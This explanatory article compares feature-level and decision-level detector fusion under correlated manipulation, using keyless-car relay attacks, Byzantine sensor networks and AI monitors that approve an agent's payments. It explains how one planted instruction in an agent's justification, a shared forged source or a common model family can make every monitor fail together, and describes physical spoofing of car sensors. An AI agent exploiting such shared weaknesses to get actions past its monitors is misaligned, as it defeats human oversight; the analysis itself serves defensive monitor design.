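# Combining detectors by features or by decisions: which resists correlated manipulation, and what this means for AI monitors

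## What is the difference between combining features and combining decisions?

Detector fusion combines the outputs of several detectors into one answer. A detector, such as a fingerprint reader or a spam filter, takes an input and classifies it as good or bad. A system can combine the features its detectors measure and make one decision from them, or it can let each detector decide separately and combine only the decisions. Engineers have compared the two approaches for decades, mostly on accuracy. The comparison changes when someone is trying to mislead the system, because a single manipulation may affect several detectors at once.

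A door lock can be built to open when its owner's phone is nearby. Radio contact does not prove that the phone is near, since two thieves, one by the phone and one by the door, can pass the messages between the two devices (a relay attack). So the lock and the phone each record the sound, the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals, and the temperature around them, and the lock compares the recordings. *Sensor-based Proximity Detection in the Face of Active Adversaries* (Shrestha, Saxena and colleagues, 2015) examined systems of this sort for parked cars, laptops and payment terminals.

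One way to build the lock is to feed every measurement into a single classifier, a program that has learned from examples to tell "phone nearby" from "phone elsewhere". The classifier makes one decision based on how closely the two sound recordings match, how many networks both devices detect and the difference in temperature. It can also learn from combinations of measurements, so it might learn that a perfect sound match counts for little when the two devices have no network in common.

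The lock can instead contain three small detectors, each of which turns its own measurements into a score between 0 and 1. The lock adds the scores and opens if the total passes 1.5. In a third version, each detector applies a cut-off of 0.5 to its own score and outputs "open" or "stay shut", and the lock follows the majority.

The last two designs look almost the same but can disagree about the same visitor. In an invented example, the scores are 0.95 for sound, 0.40 for radio and 0.45 for temperature. They add up to 1.80, so the adding lock opens, but the voting lock stays shut because two of the three detectors vote against opening. If the scores are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, the total is 1.20 and the adding lock stays shut, but the voting lock opens by two votes to one. Voting discards each detector's confidence, which limits the influence of an extreme score whether an attacker forced it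 or strong evidence justified it. The single classifier's decision in either case would depend on the examples it learned from.

### The levels of fusion and their unsettled names

These three locks stand for three levels of fusion. In feature-level fusion, one model takes the measurements of all the detectors and makes a single decision. (A feature is a quantity that a program computes from raw data, such as the match between two recordings.) In score-level fusion, each detector gives a number, and the system adds, averages or multiplies the numbers before it applies one threshold. In decision-level fusion, each detector decides alone, and a rule such as a majority vote combines the decisions. *A Comprehensive Overview of Biometric Fusion* (Singh, Singh and Ross, 2019) lists two more levels. Sensor-level fusion merges raw data, such as the pixels of two face images, before any program extracts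 features. Rank-level fusion merges ordered lists of candidates and is mostly useful when a system searches a database for a person.

Wei, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, write the levels as formulas, and the formulas make the difference easy to see. Let $D_1, \dots, D_m$ be the raw data of $m$ sensors. Let $E$ extract features, let $G$ merge several things into one, and let $H$ turn features into an output. Then

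- feature-level fusion is $Z = H(G(E(D_1), \dots, E(D_m)))$
- decision-level fusion is $Z = G(H(E(D_1)), \dots, H(E(D_m)))$

The two lines use the same components and differ only in the order of $G$ and $H$. In the upper line, $H$ takes all the sensors' data together. In the lower line, each $H$ receives data from only one sensor, so a manipulation that affects $D_1$ but not $D_2$ can change only one verdict.

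That isolation loses information. *Hybrid Fusion for Biometrics* (Tao and Veldhuis, 2008) describes how information shrinks from rich but noisy features to a single score, and then to a decision that is only a label. Combining scores also has a weakness, because the result depends on how the designer puts numbers from different detectors on a common scale. In practice, designers often can't choose freely which level to combine. Singh and colleagues say score-level fusion is the most common type in the biometric literature because commercial products readily provide scores but rarely features. If a product provides only a yes or a no, designers can combine only decisions.

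The vocabulary has long been inconsistent. In the mid-1980s a working group of the US Department of Defense numbered its fusion levels by what a system estimates, starting with objects, then situations, then threats. In 1997 the engineer Belur Dasarathy instead sorted methods by their inputs and outputs, such as "features in, decision out". Passmore, in *Reclassifying Fusion*, a preprint that draws on a catalogue of 1,647 fusion methods, counts at least ten naming schemes still in use, under which "Level 2" can mean situation assessment, feature fusion or decision fusion.

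The popular terms "early" and "late" fusion need the most care because papers define them differently. In *Early versus Late Fusion in Semantic Video Analysis* (Snoek, Worring and Smeulders, 2005), early fusion joins features before any learning. Late fusion trains one classifier on the pictures and one on the speech, then combines their scores with a third trained classifier rather than a vote. On untampered news broadcasts, late fusion did better for 14 of 20 concepts, but where early fusion did better, its margin was larger. Wei and colleagues keep "early" for raw data and call feature-level fusion "intermediate". *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (2026) applies both "late" and "decision-level" to a classifier trained on probabilities, which by the definitions above is score-level fusion with a learned rule in place of a sum. In *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration*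 (2026), the "decisions" in decision-level fusion may be either labels or confidence scores.

The example most likely to mislead a reader comes from research on self-driving cars. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compares an "early" and a "late" network that find cars and pedestrians using a camera and a laser scanner. The late network computes features from each sensor separately, joins them, and passes them to one shared output stage, without any voting. The paper therefore compares joining raw data with joining features, and doesn't test whether voting resists attack. The meaning of any result about "late fusion" depends on what the system joins.

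### Two errors and the rules that trade them

A lock at any level of fusion can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance lets a bad case through, such as a thief, and a false rejection blocks a good one, such as the owner. Shrestha and colleagues use false acceptances to measure security and false rejections to measure usability. They call them false positives and false negatives, which is natural if "positive" means "the phone is here". If "positive" instead means "this looks like an attack", a false acceptance is a false negative and a false rejection is a false positive.

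Neither error rate means much without the other. John Daugman, a computer scientist at Cambridge who works on iris recognition, points out in a technical report on decision theory that a lock that opens for everybody never falsely rejects anyone. With a single detector, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. When several detectors vote, the designer can also choose how many must accept. A k-of-n rule accepts when at least k of the n detectors accept. "Any may accept" is k = 1, "all must accept" is k = n, and a majority is any k above n/2.

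Suppose each of the three detectors in the lock is wrong about one intruder in ten and one owner in ten, and suppose their mistakes have nothing to do with each other. A single detector would then make 100 errors per 1,000 visitors of either kind. The rules do this:

| Rule | False acceptances per 1,000 intruders | False rejections per 1,000 owners |
|---|---|---|
| Any may accept (1 of 3) | 271 | 1 |
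| Majority (2 of 3) | 28 | 28 |
| All must accept (3 of 3) | 1 | 271 |

When all three detectors must accept, an intruder gets in only if all three err, which has probability 0.1³ = 0.001. The owner is shut out if at least one errs, which has probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. When any detector may accept, these two rates swap, so an intruder gets in with probability 0.271 and the owner is shut out with probability 0.001. A majority vote fails if exactly two detectors err or all three do, so both error rates are 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

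The majority looks like a free lunch here because the detectors are equally good. With unequal ones, adding a detector can do harm. Daugman, in *Combining Multiple Biometrics*, works through a strong test that errs once in 1,000 and a weak test that errs once in 100, on 100,000 impostors and 100,000 genuine users. The strong test alone makes 200 errors. If a person must pass both, the pair makes 1 false acceptance and 1,099 false rejections; if passing either is enough, the two figures change places. Either way the total is 1,100, or 5.5 times as many errors as the better test makes alone. The remedy is to move the weak test's threshold to suit the rule. If both tests must accept, the weak one has to become lenient, with a false rejection rate below twice the strong test's error rate. (How to set thresholds and rules optimally is a matter for detection theory.)

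All of these figures hold only if the detectors err independently. If the three detectors in the lock always erred on the same visitors, every entry in the table would be 100, and using three detectors would be no better than using one.

### How detectors come to fail together

The independence assumption now also matters for AI monitors, a newer kind of detector that checks the actions or text of an AI system. A monitor may be a language model, a small classifier or a rule engine, which is a program that compares fields by fixed rules. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that pays a company's bills. Several monitors check each payment before it goes out, and a rule combines their verdicts to decide whether it runs. A false acceptance sends money to a forger, while a false rejection leaves an honest supplier waiting. As with the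 lock, the designer can have one model read all the evidence and decide, which resembles feature-level fusion, or have several models each read a part and vote. The resemblance is loose, and researchers need to test whether results about sensors carry over to language models. Monitors are easy to add but not easy to make independent. Zanolini calls three models "one monitor counted three times" if they all check the same forged invoice e-mail.

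The most obvious way for detectors to fail together is to read the same input, even if different companies built them. Two sound detectors on one microphone pick up the same loudspeaker, and three excellent models that read one forged invoice all correctly read the same false account number. Detectors with separate inputs may also share one that is easy to miss. In Zanolini's experiments, every monitor checks the payment against a single source, such as the invoice, the company's vendor record or the supplier's web portal, but all of them also read the short justification that the agent attaches to the payment. An instruction planted in the justification (text meant to be obeyed as if the user had written it) therefore reaches every monitor, whereas a forged invoice reaches only those that read invoices.

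Detectors with separate inputs can still fail together if one act affects several of those inputs. Shrestha and colleagues manipulated a temperature sensor with a hair dryer. Warming air also lowers its relative humidity, so the reading of a humidity sensor in the same spot would change too, even if the two sensors were wired separately. The same can happen with text. Suppose a forged letter announces that a supplier has changed banks, and a clerk copies the new account number into the vendor record. The letter will then mislead both a monitor that reads it and a monitor that reads the record, so the two will agree on the wrong account.

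The last way detectors can fail together is by being built alike. Their inputs may be separate, but they share a weakness, so whatever defeats one defeats the others. In its risk models, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, puts parts with the same mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment into a "common cause component group", because it considers them to have a high potential to fail from the same cause. For AI monitors, the obvious similarity is the model family, meaning the base model or line of models they run on. Zanolini pictures a pool of monitors as a grid with a row for each family and a column for each source. Text that works on one family would mislead every monitor in that row, and a forged source would mislead every monitor in that column. Buying monitors from different companies helps against text that works on one family, but not against a forged source.

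Any of these routes can make detectors fail together by accident. A noisy, crowded street may cause errors in both the microphone and the radio scan on the same evening, and two models with similar training may misread the same badly scanned invoice. An engineer can measure this chance correlation on ordinary data by recording when each detector is right or wrong. A common measure, the φ coefficient, is 1 if two detectors always fail together and 0 if their failures are unrelated.

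A low φ on ordinary data is weak evidence that detectors will fail independently under attack. Sound and temperature may be almost unrelated in daily use, yet an intruder with a loudspeaker and a hair dryer can falsify both within a minute. Zanolini assumes an attacker who knows the monitors and the rule before choosing the input, and who is limited only by which monitors that input can reach. The probabilities in the table no longer apply, because such an attacker chooses which detectors fail instead of leaving it to chance. An intruder who controls the readings of two of the lock's three detectors beats the majority rule every time, instead of 28 times in 1,000.

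The attacker's success then depends on how many detectors they can mislead. Under a k-of-n rule, if the other detectors judge correctly, the attacker must mislead k detectors to force a false acceptance and n − k + 1 to force a false rejection, which leaves only k − 1 acceptances. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so requiring one more acceptance makes false acceptances harder to force but false rejections easier. If three detectors must all accept, for example, an attacker has to mislead all three to get in but only one to lock the owner out. Tests that include only break-ins miss this second kind of attack, which is why Zanolini also tries to make the monitors block correct payments. Without such attempts, requiring approval from nearly every monitor would appear to have no drawback.

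## What does detection theory predict for votes and for pooled features?

A majority vote over three detectors is also a rule about features, because each detector computes its decision from the quantities it measured. A single model given all the measurements could copy the vote exactly by applying the same three cut-offs and counting the results. Feature-level fusion can therefore use any voting rule, as well as many rules that no vote can copy, so the best feature-level rule never makes more errors than the best vote.

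This containment argument also holds under attack. For any fixed mixture of honest and manipulated cases, the best pooled rule does at least as well as the best vote. The same is true if the attacker studies the rule first and then picks the worst manipulation for it. For example, if a vote lets through at most 5% of bad cases whatever the attacker does, a pooled model that copies the vote has the same guarantee. Any other pooled rule is worth choosing only if it improves on that guarantee.

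Detection theory describes the best achievable pooled classifier, and the one a designer builds may be far from it. If a vote beats a pooled classifier in an attack experiment, the classifier was not the best one possible, usually because its designers fitted it to data without attacks. For example, a lock's classifier trained only on honest visitors and ordinary thieves may put nearly all its weight on sound, because sound was the most accurate feature in the training data and training on that data doesn't penalise relying on a feature that is easy to fake. Too little training data can also make a pooled model worse than a vote, even without an attacker.

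### Weighing votes by their reliability

In 1986, Chair and Varshney published the best way to combine detectors' decisions when only the decisions are available. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) still uses it as the reference point for networks in which one program, the fusion centre, combines reports from many sensors.

The rule works with odds. Let $a_i$ be the false acceptance rate of detector $i$ and $r_i$ its false rejection rate. A vote of "bad" from this detector multiplies the odds that the case is bad by $(1-a_i)/r_i$, and a vote of "good" multiplies them by $a_i/(1-r_i)$, which is normally below 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and if the two kinds of error cost the same, the system should block the case when

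$$\sum_{i \text{ votes bad}} \ln\frac{1-a_i}{r_i} \;+\; \sum_{i \text{ votes good}} \ln\frac{a_i}{1-r_i} \;>\; \ln\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}$$

The right-hand side reflects how common good and bad cases are before any detector votes. The result is a weighted vote in which the most reliable nodes get larger weights (*Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks*, 2013).

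If three detectors err on 1%, 10% and 20% of cases, equally often in both directions, and good and bad cases are equally common, each vote multiplies or divides the odds that a case is bad by 99, 9 or 4 respectively. If the first detector votes "good" and the other two vote "bad", the odds are 9 × 4 / 99, or about 0.36, and the system accepts. The first detector therefore always decides the outcome, and the other two have no effect. If its error rate were 5%, its factor would be 19, any two detectors would outweigh the third, and the best rule would be a plain majority. The same arithmetic explains Daugman's result that adding a weak test to a strong one can make decisions worse. At their original thresholds, the strong test has a factor of 999 and the weak one 99, so the weak test should never overturn the strong one, but the "both" and "either" rules allow it to.

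Counting votes without weights is the best rule in a narrower case, when all detectors have the same error rates and their votes are informative. Abdelkader and colleagues show that the formula then reduces to a k-of-n rule. If the two kinds of error are also equally likely, and good and bad cases are equally common, k is a simple majority.

The prior odds can outweigh a unanimous vote. If one case in 1,000 is bad, the odds against are 999 to 1. Three detectors with 10% error rates that all vote "bad" multiply the odds of a bad case by only 9³ = 729, so the formula would never block anything unless a false acceptance were considered worse than a false rejection. Designers rarely know the prior odds in practice, so *Active Authentication on Mobile Devices via Stylometry, Application Usage, Web Browsing* (2015), which used the Chair–Varshney weights to check whether a phone was still in its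 owner's hands, set the threshold by fixing one of the error rates.

The formula also assumes conditional independence, which means that once we know whether a case is good or bad, one detector's mistake gives no information about whether another has made one. Three copies of one detector with a factor of 9 should still count as 9, but multiplying their factors gives 729. Abdelkader and colleagues give a similar warning about one sensor's decision that arrives by several radio paths, which they treat as repeats of one vote. According to *Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas* (2018), the best rule for correlated votes depends on products of votes as well as on the weighted sum, so two votes together can count for more or less than they do separately. Estimating the product terms requires data on how the detectors err jointly.

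### How far one input can move the result

Five thermometers in a room read 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21 degrees. The mean and the median (the middle reading) are both 20. If someone holds a flame to one of the thermometers that read 20 and it rises to 520, the mean jumps to 120, but the median stays at 20. An attacker can move the mean any distance by heating one thermometer enough, but must tamper with three of the five to move the median outside the range of the unaltered readings.

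Statisticians say the median has bounded influence because one input can shift it only so far. A majority vote has the same property. With an odd number of detectors it is a median, because when the votes are sorted as 0s and 1s, the middle one is the majority's verdict. The adding lock from the previous section has a weaker limit, since a forged score can contribute at most 1 to the total.

By default, pooling does not limit how much one sensor can affect the result. The standard pooled test multiplies likelihood ratios, each of which is the probability of a reading in a bad case divided by its probability in a good one. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) points out that one factor near zero or infinity can ruin the product. Suppose four uncompromised sensors each favour "bad" by 5 to 1, which gives a combined ratio of 625 to 1. If an attacker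 makes a fifth sensor favour "good" by a million to one, the product falls to about 0.0006 and the system lets the case through.

Clipping each likelihood ratio, which the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1965, limits the influence of any one reading while keeping the graded evidence that a vote discards. It replaces any value above a ceiling or below a floor with that limit. With a floor of 1/10, the forged reading above can only divide the odds by 10, leaving 62.5 to 1 for "bad". Huber proved that a clipped test has the best worst-case performance when an arbitrary process replaces a given fraction of the data. However, Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021), in *Minimax Robust Detection*, note that clipping reduces performance somewhat, and that this loss is not worthwhile if extreme outliers are rare enough.

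Clipping and voting limit how much a false reading counts, but they don't make it less believable. Fauß and colleagues found that the most damaging outliers look like ordinary readings from a case of the opposite kind, rather than extreme values, as when a thief's recording resembles the owner's evening at home. The same article defines a detector's breakdown point as the share of outliers it can tolerate and still do better than guessing. The theoretical limit is 50%, but in an example with two overlapping bell curves, the breakdown point was about 28%. When good and bad cases already look alike, it takes fewer false readings to make them indistinguishable.

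Bounded influence also doesn't determine how well a rule resists an attacker who can reach several detectors. Suppose three detectors each give a suspicion reading from 0 to 1. A pooled rule weights the readings 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and blocks a case if the weighted sum exceeds 0.5. A majority rule blocks a case if at least two readings exceed 0.5. In one bad case, all three detectors read 1, and the attacker can force some of the readings to 0.

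| Detectors forced to 0 | Weighted sum | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0, blocked | 3 votes, blocked |
| First | 0.3, let through | 2 votes, blocked |
| Second and third | 0.7, blocked | 1 vote, let through |
| First and second | 0.1, let through | 1 vote, let through |

The majority survives the loss of any one detector, including the best. The weighted sum survives the loss of both minor detectors but falls with the first. Neither rule is safer in general, and counting how many detectors an attacker can mislead isn't enough to choose between them. It matters which ones a single act can reach together. (In distributed computing, a list of the sets that may fail together is called a fail-prone system.)

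The lopsided weights make sense if the first detector is a sealed sensor and the other two share an exposed cable. But if the first detector got its weight only because it was accurate on unmanipulated data, the weights tell an attacker which detector to target first. The Chair–Varshney rule has the same weakness because it bases its weights on error rates, and error rates on ordinary cases don't measure how hard a detector is to fool.

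### What a vote throws away

The loss of information can be severe. Suppose two detectors each read heads half the time and tails half the time, in both honest and manipulated cases. Their readings always match in honest cases and always differ in manipulated ones. Neither detector can do better than guess from its own reading, but a model that receives both readings can compare them and classify every case correctly.

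If each detector votes "bad" on heads, an honest case produces two votes or none, and a manipulated case always produces exactly one. Blocking on one vote catches every manipulated case but also blocks half of the honest ones. Requiring two votes catches no manipulated cases and still blocks half of the honest ones. If the second detector votes "bad" on tails instead, the two patterns swap, and there is still no threshold on the number of votes that separates honest cases from manipulated ones.

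A less usual rule does separate them, which is to block when exactly one detector votes "bad". It is one of the rules with a product term from the work on correlated decisions, since $u_1 + u_2 - 2u_1u_2$ equals 1 only when exactly one of the two votes is 1. But it works here only because a single vote fully records a coin reading. Suppose the readings are instead whole numbers from 1 to 100, again equal in honest cases and unequal in manipulated ones, and each detector votes "bad" above 50. About half of the manipulated pairs then fall on the same side of the cut-off and produce matching votes. The "exactly one" rule misses those pairs, while comparing the numbers directly catches every manipulated pair.

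Account numbers are much like these readings. The number on an invoice looks plausible on its own, and so does the number in the vendor record. The evidence of fraud is that the two differ, which a monitor can't detect if it receives only one of them. Comparing them fails, though, if one act puts the same false number in both places, as the forged letter about a new bank did in the previous section.

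### Failures with a common cause

In the previous section, a majority vote of three detectors failed 2.8% of the time when each detector failed 10% of the time, independently of the others. Suppose instead that half of each detector's failures come from a shared cause, such as a noisy street or a badly scanned invoice. This cause occurs with probability $c = 0.05$ and makes all three fail. Otherwise, each fails independently with probability $q$. For each detector to fail 10% of the time overall, we need $0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10$, so $q$ is about 0.053.

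A majority then fails either because the shared cause struck or because, without it, at least two detectors failed on their own:

$$P = c + (1-c)\,[\,3q^2(1-q) + q^3\,] \approx 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.0080 \approx 0.058$$

The failure rate is 5.8%, about twice the independent figure. Adding detectors would normally help a great deal, but here it helps very little:

| Number of detectors | Majority fails, independent failures | Majority fails, shared cause in 5% of cases |
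|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 5.13% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 5.02% |

Adding detectors can't bring the right-hand column below 5%, because every vote is wrong in 5% of cases. Changing the number of votes required doesn't help either, since a unanimous error satisfies any k-of-n rule. An engineer who tested two of these detectors on ordinary data would measure a φ coefficient of about 0.47 between their errors.

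The designer can do more by including a detector that the shared cause doesn't affect, but only if the decision rule lets that detector block a case the others accept. If the designer replaces one of the three with a detector that also fails 10% of the time, but independently of the others, the failure rate under a majority rule rises slightly, to 6.2%. The two remaining detectors still form a majority whenever the shared cause strikes. If all three must accept, false acceptances drop to about 0.5%, compared with 5.0% when all three share the cause. As usual, requiring unanimity also blocks more good cases, about 23% of them if the detectors fail on good cases in the same pattern.

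An attacker who can trigger the shared cause at will raises $c$ to 1 in the cases that matter.

### Sensors that send false reports

The largest body of theory on attacked votes deals with sensors that send false reports. Engineers call such sensors Byzantine, after Leslie Lamport's thought experiment about generals who must agree on a plan when some are traitors. The central question is how many Byzantine sensors it takes to make the votes useless to the fusion centre.

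Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, answer it for one-bit reports. All sensors have the same error rates $a$ and $r$, and a fraction $\alpha$ of them is under the attacker's control. A compromised sensor makes its own honest decision first, then changes "good" to "bad" with probability $x$ and "bad" to "good" with probability $y$. The votes are useful to the extent that "bad" is more common in bad cases than in good ones, and that gap works out as

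$$(1 - a - r)\,\bigl(1 - \alpha(x+y)\bigr)$$

The gap closes when $\alpha = 1/(x+y)$. Since neither probability can exceed 1, the smallest fraction that closes it is one half, with every compromised sensor always reversing its decision. Then a report from a 90% accurate sensor is right with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the fusion centre can do no better than rely on the prior odds. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2014), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, find the same limit for very large networks. An attacker who controls more than half of the sensors should reverse votes less often, keeping $\alpha(x+y)$ at exactly 1, because a fusion centre that knows every compromised vote is reversed can invert the votes it receives.

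An ordinary majority vote can become unreliable even when each sensor's chance of being compromised is well below one half. One example in the 2013 paper has 11 sensors that each catch 80% of bad cases and wrongly flag 10% of good ones, and 60% of cases are bad. Without an attack, its formulas give a majority error rate of about 0.7%. If each sensor has a 37% chance of being compromised, the error rate rises to about 27% when compromised sensors reverse every report, and to 29% when they only change "bad" to "good". An attacker who knows the rule can therefore cause more errors by lying selectively.

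The figure of one half assumes that sensors err independently given the truth, that each liar acts alone, and that liars know only what their own sensors measured, so they sometimes reverse a mistake and tell the truth by accident. Liars who know the truth need fewer sensors. If sensors are 90% accurate, 44% is enough, because only the honest 56% ever report correctly, which makes about half of all reports correct (0.56 × 0.9 ≈ 0.5). Kallas (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, reports a limit of 50% even for liars who know the truth, at least in large networks, which doesn't fit the arithmetic for one-bit reports.

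More detailed reports can raise the limit. In *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks*, Nadendla, Han and Varshney (2013) let each sensor send one of $M$ symbols instead of a yes or no, and find that the attacker must then control a fraction $(M-1)/M$ of the sensors, which is 75% for two-bit reports and 99.6% for eight-bit reports. This result assumes that the attacker doesn't know the thresholds that give the symbols their meaning and so can only scramble them. That makes it a weaker argument for combining scores instead of votes, because anyone can guess that a suspicion score of 0.9 is worse than one of 0.1. An attacker who knows the scale can reverse it, and if scores in good and bad cases are mirror images of each other, controlling half of the sensors is again enough.

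Most countermeasures rely on watching the sensors over time. In the simplest, the fusion centre drops sensors that disagree with the final verdict too often. Kallas reviews a majority-voting version that identified more than 95% of compromised sensors when they made up less than 40% of the network, and almost never dropped an honest one. Another scheme compares each sensor's reports with the statistics expected of an honest sensor, which can work even when most sensors are compromised. It fails if good and bad cases are equally common and the two error rates are equal, because reversed votes then have the same statistics as honest ones. Vempaty, Ray and Varshney (2012), in *False Discovery Rate Based Distributed Detection in the Presence of Byzantines*, keep all the sensors and adjust the detection settings as the estimated share of compromised sensors changes.

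Expelling liars also wastes information, since a sensor that always reverses its vote is as useful as one that never does, once the fusion centre knows which it is. *Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks* (Abrardo, Barni and colleagues, 2015) derives the best rule for a fusion centre that collects reports over several rounds and knows how often liars reverse their votes. In a simulation with ten sensors and ten rounds, four sensors always lied, and the fusion centre knew how many were lying but not which ones. Its error rate was 0.1%. When the liars instead reversed each vote with probability one half, the error rate rose to 1%, because their votes then carried no information.

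That result depends heavily on knowing the number of liars. When the fusion centre was given only a 40% chance that each sensor was a liar, consistent lying produced an error rate of 27%. This is almost exactly the probability that liars outnumber honest sensors, with ties counted as half. Ten rounds of evidence are enough to separate the sensors into two groups but not to identify which group is lying.

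All of these defences need a stable group of sensors that report falsely and a series of cases in which to identify them, and manipulated inputs often provide neither. Kallas separates attacks on the sensors from attacks on what the sensors observe, and gives an example of the second kind from radio. Some devices are allowed to use a licensed frequency only while its owner isn't transmitting, so they listen and vote on whether it is free. An attacker who wants the frequency broadcasts an imitation of the owner's signal, and every device within range reports that the frequency is busy. Each device is working correctly and has a perfect record of agreement with the majority. Defences against this attack leave the voting rule unchanged and check something else, such as where the signal comes from. Location checks fail if the attacker is close enough to the real transmitter.

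## What happened when attackers changed the surroundings that several sensors shared?

An attacker who broadcasts a false radio signal misleads every device in range without touching any of them. A thief beside a parked car can mislead its sensors in much the same way with a loudspeaker or a hair dryer. Shrestha and colleagues tested feature-level fusion and majority voting on the same recordings and manipulations, and measured how often each would let such a thief into the car.

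### Relay attacks and shared surroundings

A keyless car checks for its key by sending a random challenge over radio, and the key computes a response from a secret that the two share. In a relay attack, two thieves forward the challenge to the key and the response back to the car. Encryption doesn't stop them, because the real key computes the response. *Context-based Co-presence Detection Techniques* (Conti and Lal, 2018) describes relays that worked on ten car models from eight manufacturers, some over more than 50 metres. Another research team relayed messages over more than 300 miles.

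One defence, called distance bounding, is to time the key's response, which takes longer to arrive from a distant key. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so an extra one-microsecond delay in the key's processing makes it appear 150 metres farther away than it is. Ordinary phones rarely process messages with such precise timing.

Co-presence detection avoids the timing problem by comparing the devices' surroundings. A phone and a car in the same car park pick up similar noise, many of the same Wi-Fi access points and roughly the same temperature, whereas a phone across town does not. Each device records for a few seconds, and the phone encrypts its recording before sending it to the car for comparison. *Next2You* (Fomichev, Abanto-Leon and colleagues, 2021) names two commercial products that use this method, Futurae Authentication and Apple's Auto Unlock.

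Encryption protects a reading only after the sensor has taken it, so it can't stop someone nearby from changing the air, sound or radio signals around the sensor. Truong, Gao and colleagues modelled such an attacker in *Comparing and Fusing Different Sensor Modalities for Relay Attack Resistance in Zero-Interaction Authentication*. The attacker can add signals near the unattended car but can't remove any, and can falsify only one kind of reading at a time. Against this attacker, a lock that used only sound accepted every distant phone, one that used only Bluetooth accepted 99%, and one that used only Wi-Fi accepted 75%. Pooling the features of all the sensors reduced false acceptances to 3.0% when the attacker falsified sound and 1.2% for Bluetooth, but only to 65.8% for Wi-Fi.

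Shrestha and colleagues assumed a stronger attacker, a thief who can falsify several kinds of reading at once. The thief can also add radio signals at both ends without the phone's owner noticing, because people can't perceive radio waves.

### How one act changes several readings

The team tried the manipulations by hand, mostly with household equipment. To falsify sound, they used Skype to stream the noise around the phone to a loudspeaker near the other device. Over Wi-Fi, this fooled the sound detector every time in four of the background noise combinations they tested, but over a mobile connection it succeeded at most 60% of the time. It never worked when there was already a lot of high-frequency sound around the other device. For radio, they set up a cheap router to imitate a known access point and varied its apparent signal strength over a wide range. They accepted that others had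 already demonstrated Bluetooth imitation.

Physical readings look harder to falsify, since nobody can heat a whole car park. But the thief only has to change the air next to the sensor, and can follow progress on a second sensor placed beside it:

- **Temperature.** A hair dryer raised the reading from about 27 °C to 35 °C in under four minutes and held it within 0.3 °C for more than a minute. An ice cube lowered it from 30 °C to 25 °C.
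- **Humidity.** A cup of hot coffee raised relative humidity from 55% to 65% and kept it within three percentage points for 106 seconds. The hair dryer lowered it.
- **Gas.** Cigarette smoke, car exhaust and aerosol spray all raised the carbon monoxide reading, which then took a long time to fall. A kitchen extractor fan lowered it.
- **Altitude.** The device works out altitude from air pressure, so an air pump and a plastic bag around the sensor changed the reading by more than 60 metres.

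Many of these acts also change readings the thief would prefer to leave alone. If the car is colder than the phone but equally humid, the hair dryer corrects the temperature but makes the humidity no longer match. It also makes noise and briefly raises the gas reading. Coffee warms the air as well as moistening it, and melting ice can alter the humidity. The air pump is noisy, and sealing the sensor in a bag makes it hard to adjust the temperature, humidity or gas around it.

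After these trials, Shrestha and colleagues listed six combinations of readings that their methods could falsify together. All six include both Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, at least one includes altitude, and none includes both temperature and humidity. A more skilled attacker might manage other combinations, but the list shows that correlated manipulation can also help the defender, if changing one reading moves another in the wrong direction for the attacker.

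### How the attacks were simulated

The comparison of fusion methods used recorded data, which the team altered by computer. It covered three systems:

| System | Sensors | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Audio and radio | Sound, Bluetooth, Wi-Fi | 2,303 samples, about half from devices that were together |
| Physical | Temperature, humidity, gas, altitude | 21,320 pairs made from 207 recordings at 21 places |
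| Combined | All seven | 335 samples from devices together, 203 from devices apart |

The audio and radio data came from Truong and colleagues, whose five testers carried phones and tablets in Helsinki and in Birmingham, Alabama, for 15 days. Two people collected the data for the combined system over ten days.

The classifiers were decision trees, which check inputs against a series of thresholds, and random forests, which combine many such trees. Their inputs were measures of how much the two devices' readings differed, such as the share of access points that only one device detected. The pooled classifier received all these measures, while the majority vote used a separate classifier for each sensor. The team split the data into tenths and tested on each tenth after training on the other nine.

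A program simulated each attack by changing only the test samples from devices that were apart. To falsify sound, it added the phone's recording to the car's. To falsify Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, it added to each device's readings the transmitters that only the other had detected. For the physical system, it set the difference between the two devices' readings to zero. For the physical readings in the combined system, it used a typical difference between devices that really were together, because two real sensors seldom agree exactly.

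### Sound and radio

The table gives the share of distant phones that the lock falsely accepted.

| Falsified readings | Feature-level fusion | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Sound | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Bluetooth | 2.7% | 9.0% |
| Wi-Fi | 99.8% | 8.0% |
| Sound and Bluetooth | 3.6% | 96.0% |
| Sound and Wi-Fi | 100% | 96.0% |
| Bluetooth and Wi-Fi | 99.8% | 100% |
| All three | 100% | 100% |

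Wi-Fi was the most accurate of the three sensors on ordinary data, and the pooled classifier learned to depend on it. Falsifying Wi-Fi alone was therefore enough to get almost every distant phone accepted. Under voting, the same attack produces only one of the two acceptances the thief needs. It then succeeds if either of the other two sensors wrongly accepts the phone, which happened for 8.0% of distant phones.

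Falsifying sound and Bluetooth reversed the result. The pooled classifier still had genuine Wi-Fi readings and rejected nearly all the distant phones, much as the weighted sum in the previous section still worked after losing its two minor detectors. The vote failed because two false acceptances formed a majority.

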